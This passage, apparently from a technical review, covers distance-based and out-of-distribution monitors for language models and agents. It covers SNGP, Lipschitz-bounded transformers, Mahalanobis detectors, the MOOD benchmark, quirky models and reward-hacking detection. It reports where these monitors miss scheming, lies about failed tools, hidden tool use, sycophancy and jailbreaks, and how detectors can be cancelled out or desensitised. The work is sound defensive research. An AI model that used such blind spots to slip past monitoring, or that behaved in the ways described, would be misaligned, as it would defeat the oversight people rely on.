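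An agent in such environments needs outside help or an extra assumption. Suppose its first action leads either to high reward forever or to no reward forever, and it has no information about which action does which. It can't learn by trying one, because a wrong choice is permanent. In the theorem, the agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm but asks the mentor for help in unfamiliar states, and the mentor demonstrates the right action.

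Let R(T) be the total reward that the agent is expected to lose over T steps compared with the mentor, and let Q(T) be the number of times it asks. The theorem guarantees that

$$\frac{R(T)}{T}\to 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{Q(T)}{T}\to 0\qquad\text{as }T\to\infty.$$

If Q(T) grew like √T, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million, so its average rate of asking would fall from 1% to 0.1%. Over a long enough period, the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and needs little help.

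The central assumption is local generalization, which means the agent can apply what it learned in one state to similar states, though less reliably as the states become less similar. The algorithm must also compute the similarity between states perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. The remaining conditions are an available mentor and standard limits on the complexity of the set of possible policies.

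The local generalization assumption is hard to satisfy in CoinRun if similarity means pixel distance. A 16-pixel coin behind the agent can reverse the correct move, even though the frame otherwise matches one in which the agent should go right. The theorem allows any representation of the state, so one that treated these frames as very different could satisfy the assumption. According to Plaut, it is an open question whether standard detectors in effect compute similarity in a suitable space.

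Asking for help also works only if the agent cooperates. Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent might misreport its uncertainty to avoid asking. He intends the approach as part of training, not as a monitor that catches misaligned agents after deployment. A separate distance monitor would not need the agent to report anything, although one that uses the agent's features would still depend on what those features contain.

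Without a mentor, an agent can fall back on a safe policy. Plaut summarizes a theorem by Liaw and Plaut (2026) in which the agent either follows its learned policy or abstains for a reward of zero. The learned policy earns a positive reward on fully familiar inputs, and that reward can change only gradually with distance from them. For example, if the reward starts at 1 and can fall by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, the policy does at least as well as abstaining on any input up to a distance of 2.

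The agent tries its learned policy only at distances where mistakes can't do too much harm, and gradually learns where it should abstain. Over time, its average loss compared with the best possible choices approaches zero. This result requires states to arrive independently, which isn't true of successive frames in a game. It also requires rewards to change gradually with distance, so a moved coin poses the same difficulty as before.

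Stopping is the simplest response, and Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) tested it on agents built from 12 language models in 144 simulated tasks. According to Plaut, telling the agents to quit whenever they couldn't rule out harm raised average safety scores by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The agents judged the risk themselves, without a distance score. The experiment didn't test instructions that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not account for the whole improvement.

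## Whether the constraints carry over to transformers and large language models

Most of the evidence on SNGP and related methods comes from image networks with tens of millions of parameters (learned weights). Large language models have billions of parameters and use a different design, the transformer. A monitor can measure distances between the features of any language model without changing how the model trains, but the full SNGP method requires constraining the encoder and replacing the output layer.

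A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Its layers alternate between self-attention, which mixes information from different tokens, and small networks that process each token's vector separately. Both kinds of layer have residual connections, so the theorem about residual blocks seems like it should apply.

### SNGP on BERT

In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced SNGP and tested it on a language task as well as on photographs. For the language task, they took BERT-base, a transformer with about 110 million parameters already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to recognize requests to a dialogue system.

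The dataset, CLINC, covers 150 services with 150 training sentences each. It also has 1,500 requests that none of these services can handle, which the researchers kept out of training and used to test detection. The table gives averages over ten training runs. The ensemble has ten separately trained models.

| Version | AUROC | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
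| Plain BERT | 0.897 | 2.4 points | 10 ms |
| Normalization only | 0.922 | 3.7 points | 17 ms |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.941 | 7.5 points | 19 ms |
| Both (SNGP) | 0.969 | 1.4 points | 17 ms |
| Ensemble | 0.964 | 1.3 points | 84 ms |

SNGP matched the ensemble in about a fifth of the time. With BERT, adding normalization to the Gaussian process layer almost halved the share of pairs in the wrong order, from 5.9% to 3.1%, although it had brought no improvement on CIFAR-10 in the 2022 comparison. Using either normalization or the Gaussian process layer alone made BERT's confidence less accurate, but using both made it more accurate. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary requests would catch about 84% of the unsupported ones with SNGP and 56% with plain BERT.

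This is a strong result for the combined method, but the method may have constrained the transformer very little. In their 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues normalized only the layer on top of BERT. If the 2020 experiment used the same setup, nothing limited how much BERT's own layers could distort distances. The result would then be evidence that the distances between pretrained features are already useful, and that one normalized layer and a Gaussian process can use them.

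### Plex

In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022) drew a similar conclusion. They added Gaussian process layers to large pretrained transformers and left out spectral normalization because they found the Gaussian process layer sufficient. They reasoned that pretraining had already given the model features whose distances follow meaning. Their language models were versions of T5, a transformer that reads and writes text, with about 77, 250 and 880 million parameters.

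The researchers built a larger intent dataset, NaLUE, by combining CLINC with two other datasets. It has more than 50,000 requests and about 260 intents, and the model answers with three tokens, such as food delivery, Uber and order. The far-OOD test used requests unrelated to any known service. For the near-OOD test, the researchers held back a fifth of the intents in each domain, so a bank's chatbot might get a kind of banking request that was not in its training data. The score was the average entropy of the three output tokens.

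| Method | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain T5 | 0.987 | 0.877 |
| Gaussian process layer | 0.997 | 0.884 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.998 | 0.917 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.999 | 0.909 |
| BatchEnsemble with Gaussian process layer | 0.997 | 0.890 |
| Ensemble | 0.991 | 0.884 |
| Ensemble with Gaussian process layer | 0.999 | 0.916 |

Monte Carlo dropout averages the outputs of several passes through the network with different random parts switched off, and BatchEnsemble trains several networks that share most of their weights. Neither method measures distance, but both beat the Gaussian process layer on near-OOD requests. Adding that layer helped the ordinary ensemble but hurt BatchEnsemble, so its benefit on the harder near-OOD test is unreliable.

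The image models in the same study benefited even less. A large vision transformer separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 0.986 both with and without a Gaussian process layer added in fine-tuning. That is well above the 0.913 that Mukhoti and colleagues reported for DDU on a smaller network. Pretraining performance had a correlation of 0.99 with detection performance. The transformer's advantage may come partly from its pretraining images, which came from the web and probably included many of the subjects in CIFAR-100.

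BERT-base appears to be the largest language model with published results for spectral normalization and a Gaussian process layer together, although work since 2022 may include a larger one. Plex used the Gaussian process layer without spectral normalization in models eight times that size. All of these models are far smaller than current language models.

### Why self-attention has no Lipschitz bound

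The theorem about residual blocks requires each block's inner function to multiply distances by at most a constant below 1. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard self-attention can multiply them by an arbitrarily large factor.

Their proof is easiest to follow when each of the N tokens is a single number. Self-attention replaces token i with a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on products of pairs:

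$$f_i=\sum_{j=1}^{N}P_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{a x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{a x_i x_k}}.$$

The constant a comes from the layer's weights. When $x_i=0$, every product is zero, so all the tokens get equal weight. The rate at which the output then changes with $x_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_i}=a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N)+\frac1N.$$

The variance has no upper limit, so the rate of change has none either. For three tokens with values 0, 10 and −10, and a = 1, the variance is about 67, and moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to 0.67. If the other two values are 100 and −100, the rate is about 6,667.

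Spectral normalization doesn't solve this. It limits the weights, and therefore a, but tokens that are far enough apart still produce the same stretching when a is small.

Most transformers rescale their vectors between layers, which keeps the inputs to attention within a limited range. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that self-attention is Lipschitz on such a range, but say the constant may still be very large. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) also describes attention as locally but not globally Lipschitz, with a bound that grows with the length of the text and the size of the vectors.

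Kim and colleagues also propose a replacement that sets the weights by the distance between two tokens' vectors instead of their product. This version has a finite bound if the layer uses the same matrix for both tokens. Dividing the layer's output by that bound then makes at least the attention blocks satisfy the theorem.

They tested how the constraints affect performance by training small transformers to predict the next character in English text. With two layers, the fully constrained version had a test loss of 1.246, compared with 1.061 for standard attention. The constrained version improved as layers were added, reaching 1.029 with 16. Standard attention reached 1.017 with eight layers and failed to train with more than ten. At this scale, the constrained version can therefore come close to standard attention's loss if it has twice as many layers. The experiment measured prediction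 and stability, but didn't test whether the features were better at revealing unfamiliar text.

### Transformers trained under a bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, constrained every weight matrix throughout training. They removed the layers that rescale vectors, reduced the products inside attention, and replaced the usual residual connection with a weighted average. In a network of N blocks, each block computes

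$$h(x)=\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,g(x).$$

If g stretches distances by at most 1, so does h, and the bound no longer grows with depth.

A transformer with two million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's text with a tight Lipschitz bound of less than 2, had a lower test loss than a standard baseline, although the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. The results were much worse for transformers with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy here is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly.

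| Limit on each weight matrix | Lipschitz bound of the network | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard design) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

To match the standard design, the constrained network needed four times as much training data and a sensitivity bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to guarantee anything. Its real sensitivity is probably far lower. On one large batch of text, the largest value inside the constrained network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard network.

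These are all upper bounds, but preventing feature collapse requires a lower bound. The averaging design provides one when no g increases distances. Each block then keeps at least 1 − 2/N of any distance, so 12 blocks keep at least (5/6)¹², or 11%. The distortion is at most 9, compared with at most 530,000 for 12 ordinary residual blocks with α = 0.5. The network with 21.2% accuracy, which lost almost half its accuracy, appears to meet this condition, apart from its output layer.

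These transformers also learned under the constraint from the start, unlike pretrained language models. Rescaling a pretrained model's weights would change what it computes. For example, if a matrix's largest singular value is 50, using spectral normalization to reduce it to 1 divides the matrix's outputs by 50, and the model would need further training to recover. Developers do limit some weights in very large models. Newhouse and colleagues cite an optimizer for trillion-parameter training that constrains the weights used to compute attention's dot products. It does this to keep training stable, and it puts no lower bound on distances.

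### Distance between texts

Even if a transformer preserved distance perfectly, the distance would have to be a sensible one. For text, it would have to measure difference in meaning, and nobody can write down a formula for that. A constrained transformer instead preserves the distance between its input vectors, position by position.

Suppose a user sends an assistant a 20-word request to delete a test database, and the vectors for any two different words are a distance of 1 apart. Replacing "test" with "production" changes one position, so the distance between the original and edited requests is 1. Adding "please" at the start instead shifts every original word by one position, so all 21 positions differ. The distance is then √21, or about 4.6, which makes the harmless change more than four times as large as the dangerous one.

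Newhouse and colleagues define distance by the single position that changes most. By that measure, both changes have a size of 1, and so does replacing the whole request with an unrelated one.

Liu and colleagues (2020) argue that the two bi-Lipschitz bounds usually lead a network to preserve meaningful distances. But both bounds apply to every pair of inputs alike, so they can't make a network sensitive to "production" and indifferent to "please".

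Another problem is that the guarantee covers the vectors at all positions together, while many detectors use only the last one. A transformer that returned its input unchanged would preserve every distance, but its last vector would be identical for any two requests that ended with the same word.

Pretraining could make up for the missing formula, since a model that has learned to predict text may place sentences with similar meanings close together. Tran and colleagues drop normalization for this reason, relying on an empirical claim instead of a guarantee. The near-OOD results for T5 suggest that the learned distances separate topics much better than they separate requests within a topic.

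### Far from which data

In the CLINC experiment, a request was "familiar" if it concerned one of the 150 services. A general-purpose assistant has no such list. Its pretraining data may include almost every kind of text, while its later training covers a much narrower set of conversations. A request in Swahili could be close to the pretraining data but far from the later training data.

The narrower, later training set seems more relevant to goal misgeneralization, because developers use it to try to teach the model what to aim for. But a model can also keep goals or habits from pretraining, and we can't determine from an input's distance to the later data which of them the model will act on.

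Using all the data creates a problem for SNGP's output layer, because the layer's variance falls as training data accumulate. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' one-dimensional test, a million points erased the uncertainty in the gap, and even the small transformers in Newhouse and colleagues' study trained on 700 million tokens. A language model's features have many more dimensions, so erasing the uncertainty may take more than a million points, but more data still reduces it. The layer's size would be manageable. With 1,024 cosine waves and the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, it would have about 131 million weights, which is modest for a model with eight billion parameters.

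Long answers add another difficulty, because the model produces a score for every token. Averaging these scores worked for the three-token answers in NaLUE, but if the wrong goal affects one decisive token in a 200-token answer, that token's score has a weight of only 0.5% in the average.

### Different features for different prompts

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a standard language model almost surely gives different prompts different features, even in the last token's vector alone, which seems to remove the danger of feature collapse.

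The proof treats the model's features as a function of its weights θ. For two prompts s and s′ with features r, it considers the squared distance

$$D(\theta)=\|r(s;\theta)-r(s';\theta)\|^2.$$

The usual components of a transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, and so is D. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, such as a curve in a plane. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, so D is not zero everywhere. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have probability zero of giving both prompts the same features. A step of gradient descent can't map a region of weight space with volume into a set with no volume, so the result still holds after any finite number of training steps.

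The researchers also looked for exceptions in trained models by comparing about five billion pairs of prompts, and found no pair with the same features. In Llama 3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. An algorithm based on the theorem recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small's feature vectors at every position in one layer.

The theorem depends on the inputs being text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that transformers are not invertible for arbitrary input vectors, because attention and other components can map different vectors to the same result.

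A model can give every input a distinct feature and still have distances between features that aren't useful. For example, a model with one weight θ might turn an input x into the feature θx. The inputs 1 and 2 get the same feature only if θ is exactly 0, which a random draw will never produce. But if θ is 0.000001, their features are only a millionth apart. A model could also number every possible prompt in alphabetical order. No two prompts would share a feature, but the distances wouldn't measure differences in meaning.

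The bi-Lipschitz condition is useful here only with a limit on distortion. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has a finite number of possible prompts. If they all have different features, the smallest ratio of feature distance to input distance is above zero, so the model meets the condition automatically, but the distortion could be extremely large.

The recovery algorithm doesn't need good distances either. It runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed features, so a tiny difference is enough. A monitor has to detect whether a difference is larger than the ordinary variation between prompts. In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, where the right answer was always option A in training, a new question almost surely gets features that no training question had, whether its right answer is at A or at C.

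## Distance scores on the activations of large language models

The simplest way to measure how unfamiliar a text is to a language model requires no change to the model. A monitor records the model's features, also called activations, on ordinary text and measures how far the features of a new text lie from them. However, the distance between two texts' features is not guaranteed to reflect how different the texts are.

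### Early uses

In 2022, Ren and colleagues tried distance scores on models that summarize or translate text. According to *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026), Ren's team averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a text, fitted a Gaussian distribution to the averages from the training data, and scored new texts by their Mahalanobis distance from it. They hoped to catch failures like that of a model trained on BBC articles, which often wrote only "All images are copyrighted" when it had to summarize articles from CNN.

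In the same year, Bai and colleagues used outlier detection to reject harmful or unusual requests to an assistant, and found that this became easier with larger models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested a version of Bai and colleagues' score, a modified Mahalanobis distance, and found that it did worse than the plain Mahalanobis distance.

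Developers more often rely on guard models, which are classifiers that label a conversation with a language model as safe or unsafe. A guard model can fail on attacks that its training data didn't include. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested the guard model LlamaGuard-8B on 100 unsafe prompts. It caught 72% of them in plain English, but only 12% when the same prompts were encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. The paper's own guard model uses the Mahalanobis distance to flag unfamiliar attacks and caught 95.5% of them. But its training included jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) as examples of outliers, so this result is weak evidence that it would catch failures that nobody anticipated.

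### The MOOD benchmark

Existing guard models are hard to test on new failures because they were trained on huge safety datasets that may include almost any known failure. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoid this problem by training their own. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has a training set of 85,164 conversations labeled safe or unsafe that excludes seven kinds of misbehavior. They then tested whether monitors built from this set could detect those seven kinds.

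They combined the guard model with two detectors. The first scores a conversation by how far the guard model's features for its last token lie, in Mahalanobis distance, from those of safe training conversations. The second uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For this, they fine-tuned another model on the safe conversations, so that unfamiliar ones should surprise it. The combined score is a weighted sum,

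$$S(x)=S_{\rm guard}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\rm OOD}(x),$$

where λ is the largest weight that doesn't lower recall on unsafe conversations of the familiar kind. The seven unfamiliar kinds played no part in choosing it.

The table gives recall with Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, at a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. The first four kinds of failure involve unfamiliar prompts. The next three pair ordinary prompts with unfamiliar answers.

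| Failure | What the assistant does | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | Pretends that a failed or nonexistent tool worked | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | Uses a tool without being asked and conceals it | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
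| Scheming | Plans harm in its reasoning and tries to avoid detection | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | Steers the user toward harmful actions | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | Misbehaves as in the training data | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average | | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

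The published average includes the familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. Over the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 38.1% with the Mahalanobis distance and to 39.2% with both detectors. Jailbreaks and scheming account for about three-fifths of the gain from the Mahalanobis distance. The monitor still misses nearly all of the insecure code and nearly all of the lies about missing tools.

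The way the scores combine may explain some of these misses. Feng and colleagues describe flagging a conversation if it looks either unsafe or unfamiliar, but in a weighted sum one score can cancel the other. Suppose the threshold is 0 and an unfamiliar conversation gets 5 points from the detector. If the guard model gives it −2, the total is 3 and the monitor flags it. If the guard model confidently rates the conversation as safe and gives it −6, the total is −1 and it passes. A confident mistake by the guard model can therefore cancel the detector's score in the cases where the detector would help most.

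The gain also depends on how many false alarms people will accept. At a false positive rate of 2%, adding the Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from 44.1% to 56.3%, but at 0.5%, recall rose only from 33.7% to 34.9%. These figures come from a separate table in which recall at a 1% false positive rate is 43.1%, not 44.8%, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Labeled examples of other failures sometimes helped much more than distance. When Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven kinds of failure and tested them on the seventh, recall reached 81.6% for scheming and 30.7% for missing tools. Part of the improvement came from similarities between the test sets, since the two kinds of tool deception have a lot in common. For jailbreaks, recall with the extra training was 61.2%, slightly less than Mahalanobis distance achieved without it.

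### False alarms in Swahili

To measure false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar text, Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them on its own, 10.9% when combined with perplexity, and 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis distance. With the Mahalanobis distance, the overall false positive rate would rise from 1% to about 3% if 2% of an assistant's harmless conversations were in Swahili.

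Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut the false alarms to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. It may seem odd that 20 examples among tens of thousands can do this, but it follows from how the Mahalanobis distance works. Suppose the features of N training conversations have a variance of 1 along some direction, and Swahili conversations all lie δ away from the mean in that direction. Adding n of them raises the variance to about 1 + nδ²/N. The direction's contribution to the squared distance then falls from δ² to

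$$\frac{\delta^2}{1+n\delta^2/N}\;<\;\frac{N}{n}.$$

With N = 50,000, n = 20 and δ = 200, the contribution falls from 40,000 to about 2,350. If the other directions together contribute 4,900, the total distance drops from 212 to 85, which is within the range of 50 to 100 that Feng and colleagues describe as typical.

The repair makes the detector less sensitive to any other change that shifts the activations in the same direction. Average recall didn't fall here, but none of the seven failure sets consists of Swahili conversations. If developers added harmless conversations in which the assistant admits that a tool failed, the detector could start to treat lies about failed tools as familiar too. This would happen if the features mainly encode that a tool failed, and not whether the assistant was honest about it.

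### Larger models and lost distinctions

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of different sizes. The table gives average recall, again including the familiar unsafe conversations.

| Model | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.4% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
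| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 32.9% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 43.0% | 40.8% |

In the Qwen family, the smallest model with both detectors slightly outperformed a guard model about 20 times its size. Feng and colleagues expect the upward trend to continue in larger models, but in the Gemma family, the gain from the two detectors shrank from 6.9 percentage points at 9 billion parameters to 0.4 at 27 billion, while the guard model improved a little. They suspect that the training settings, which they kept the same for all sizes, did not suit the largest model. Size also did little to improve detection of the hardest failures. With the Mahalanobis distance, Qwen2.5 32B caught 3.6% of the lies about missing tools and 3.2% of the insecure code.

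To see why detection varied so much, Feng and colleagues projected the features of Qwen2.5 32B onto the directions of greatest variation. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line running from safe to unsafe, and the sycophantic and controlling conversations lay along it too. These failures may not really be unfamiliar, but Feng and colleagues favor the explanation that the model's features collapse distinctions that didn't matter in its training data. They didn't test this explanation directly, for example by training a classifier to find the lost distinctions in the features.

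Fine-tuning the guard model still helped detection overall. With features from the original pretrained model, average recall was 39.4%, barely better than without a detector. According to Feng and colleagues, the fine-tuned features work better because the guard model bases its judgment on the last token's vector, so training concentrates information about the whole conversation there.

### Averaging over tokens

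Using the last token mattered as much as the fine-tuning. When Feng and colleagues averaged the guard model's features over all tokens instead, recall fell from 44.8% to 39.3%. The perplexity score is also an average, which may be why it did so badly on tool deception. Only a few tokens are surprising in a conversation about a failed tool call, whereas a sycophantic answer contains surprising flattery throughout.

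Averaging can also hide an anomaly that affects every token. Hofmann and colleagues show this with two-token texts in which each token has two features. In familiar texts, one token is near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In unfamiliar texts, the tokens are near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No token in one group resembles any token in the other, but every text averages to roughly (0, 0), so no score based on the average can separate the groups.

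Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For token vectors $z_s$ and a learned vector w, it computes

$$\bar z=\sum_s a_s z_s,\qquad a_s=\frac{e^{\beta\,w^{\top}z_s}}{\sum_r e^{\beta\,w^{\top}z_r}}.$$

With β = 0, all tokens get equal weight. A larger β gives more weight to tokens that match w. In the two-token example, Hofmann and colleagues measured the match by distance instead of by this product, and training moved w close to one of the familiar tokens, say (1, 1). In a familiar text, one token then matches w and gets nearly all the weight, so the weighted average is near (1, 1). In an unfamiliar text, both tokens are equally far from w, so the weighted average stays near (0, 0). This separates the familiar texts from the unfamiliar ones perfectly.

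On a summarization model trained on BBC articles, the Mahalanobis distance with plain averaging missed 39.7% of unfamiliar texts at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. The best earlier method, Deep SVDD, missed 27.8%, and AP-OOD missed 4.7%. AP-OOD's improvement was largest for news from CNN and the Daily Mail, the unfamiliar texts most like the training data. The gain was much smaller on a translation model, where AP-OOD missed 70.4% of unfamiliar texts and perplexity missed 77.1%.

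### Scores that point the wrong way

A distance score can also rank unfamiliar texts as more familiar than familiar ones. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, used nine numbers to summarize how a text's features change from layer to layer, and treated non-hateful tweets as the familiar data. A linear classifier trained on labeled examples detected hateful tweets from these numbers with an AUROC of 0.644. The Mahalanobis distance computed from the same numbers had an AUROC of 0.444, so hateful tweets tended to score as more familiar than non-hateful ones.

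The hateful tweets as a group were centered farther from the familiar average, but they were also more alike. For a group of texts with center ν and covariance C, the average squared distance from the familiar mean μ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[d^2\big]=(\nu-\mu)^{\top}P(\nu-\mu)+\mathrm{tr}(PC),$$

where P is approximately the inverse covariance of the familiar data. The first term measures how far away the group's center is, and the second how widely the group spreads around it. For the hateful tweets, the first term was 0.38 higher than for the harmless ones, but the second was 2.08 lower.

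The effect can occur even with a single feature that follows a bell curve in both groups. Suppose familiar texts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, while unfamiliar texts have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The average squared distance from zero is then 4 for familiar texts and 2 for unfamiliar ones. Ranking texts by the feature itself gives an AUROC of 0.67, but ranking them by distance from zero gives about 0.41.

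Reversing the ranking would correct these cases but make others wrong, and a developer without labeled examples of the failure can't tell when to reverse it. In Saghir's tests, distance ranked examples in the right direction for spam (0.742) but in the wrong direction for ironic tweets (0.435). Distance did better than chance in five of ten other comparisons, and the other five were inconclusive. All the models had at most four billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

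Saghir also found that text length can make a detector look good. One score separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919, which fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only messages of similar length. Feng and colleagues report that familiar and unfamiliar conversations in MOOD overlap considerably in length. This makes the same flaw less likely there, but doesn't remove it as comparing only conversations of similar length would.

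### Sparse features

A large model's feature vector has thousands of entries, and each can reflect many unrelated properties of the text. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures distance after passing the features through a sparse autoencoder. This network typically converts a vector of about 4,000 numbers into one of about 16,000, of which only 100 or so are nonzero for any given text. Each number in the new vector is meant to stand for one recognizable concept.

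Chen and colleagues grouped safe texts into clusters and tried two scores. The simpler one uses only the concepts most often active in safe texts and measures how far a new text is from the nearest cluster's average. The other learns which concepts are needed to reconstruct the texts in each cluster, and uses the reconstruction error as its score. They tested both on harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreaks. The table shows their results averaged over five models with 8 to 26 billion parameters.

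| Method | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% |
| Mixture of several Gaussians | 0.903 | 61% |
| Sparse features, most frequent concepts | 0.904 | 47% |
| Sparse features, learned concepts | 0.909 | 62% |
| Linear classifier trained on unsafe examples | 0.986 | 94% |

The learned version detected considerably more unsafe text than the Mahalanobis distance, even though their AUROCs were close. But a mixture of Gaussians did almost as well on the ordinary features, so sparsity may matter less than allowing for several clusters of safe text. The linear classifier did far better than all of them on the kinds of unsafe text it was trained on.

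The simpler sparse score failed when Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that it had not been trained on. Its AUROC dropped to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model, and in three of six models the score generally ranked unsafe texts as more familiar than safe ones. Adjusting the score for each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe texts and 1% of the new harmless ones, raised the AUROC to at least 0.962. Like the Swahili repair, this adjustment works once somebody has identified the harmless novelty, but it also needs examples of the unsafe behavior, which the Swahili repair did not.

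Deep SVDD, the detector that Trinh and colleagues had tried in CoinRun, averaged 0.491 in this comparison, about chance level. This supports the suspicion that it failed in CoinRun partly because it is a weak detector. However, it beat the Mahalanobis distance on Hofmann and colleagues' summarization task.

### Models with two modes of behavior

In the tests so far, the unfamiliar texts differ from the familiar ones in content. "Quirky" models come closer to goal misgeneralization, because a small change in the prompt makes them answer by a different rule. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it mentioned "Bob". In one task, the model judged additions, and when the prompt mentioned Bob, it accepted a sum only if the first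 digit was one too high.

Mallen and colleagues built a detector from Alice's easy questions alone. At each layer, a simple classifier used the features to estimate whether a statement was true, and the detector measured the Mahalanobis distance of these estimates from their usual values. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95. But every erroneous case contained Bob's name, so the detector may have detected the name instead of the change in behavior.

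Johnston and colleagues made the test harder by using 16 names for each mode. The detector's training data contained four of the "Alice-like" names, and the test used other names from both groups. This lowered AUROC on most tasks. The Mahalanobis distance, now computed directly from the model's features, had an average AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral 7B and 0.741 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The results differed greatly between tasks. Averaged across all the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tried on Llama, the AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks, but only 0.528 for judging the sentiment of reviews and 0.494 for questions about city populations. Llama had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names in both of these tasks. In the population task, the proportion of true statements changed drastically between the detector's training data and the test, a flaw that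 may have contributed to the low score.

When one score failed on a task, switching to another rarely helped. The Mahalanobis results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a nearest-neighbor method and 0.99 with those of a score based on sparse features. Adding unlabeled examples from the test helped more, and the best detector then reached 0.936 on Mistral. However, a monitor that has to catch the first failure won't have such examples.

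On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where both rules gave the same answer and 0.790 on questions where they gave different answers, so detection did not depend on the model giving a wrong answer. The distance evidently responded to the context that selects the rule. This could be an advantage for goal monitoring, since a monitor that detects the context can raise an alarm before the model does anything wrong.

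But the signal is easier to detect in quirky models than in a misgeneralizing agent. Fine-tuning rewarded the model for telling the two groups of names apart, so its features had to encode the difference. In CoinRun, training never rewarded the agent for distinguishing a coin at the wall from a coin elsewhere. Poor results on quirky models are therefore a bad sign for the harder problem, but good results may not carry over to it.

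### Reward hacking

Developers commonly train assistants with a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which answers they will prefer. The assistant learns to give answers that score highly. In reward hacking, it finds answers that score highly because of flaws in the reward model. The score acts like a proxy goal, although here the feedback itself is flawed.

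*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) examines this with InfoRM, a reward model whose features pass through an information bottleneck that keeps what helps predict people's preferences and filters out the rest. The familiar data are the assistant's answers from before reinforcement learning, and each new answer is scored by its Mahalanobis distance from them. Reward-hacked answers were consistently outliers, while normal answers from the trained assistant stayed close to the familiar data.

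This approach is nearly the opposite of spectral normalization, because it deliberately discards most differences between inputs and uses human judgments to choose which to keep. A CoinRun monitor built this way would need human judgments about coins.

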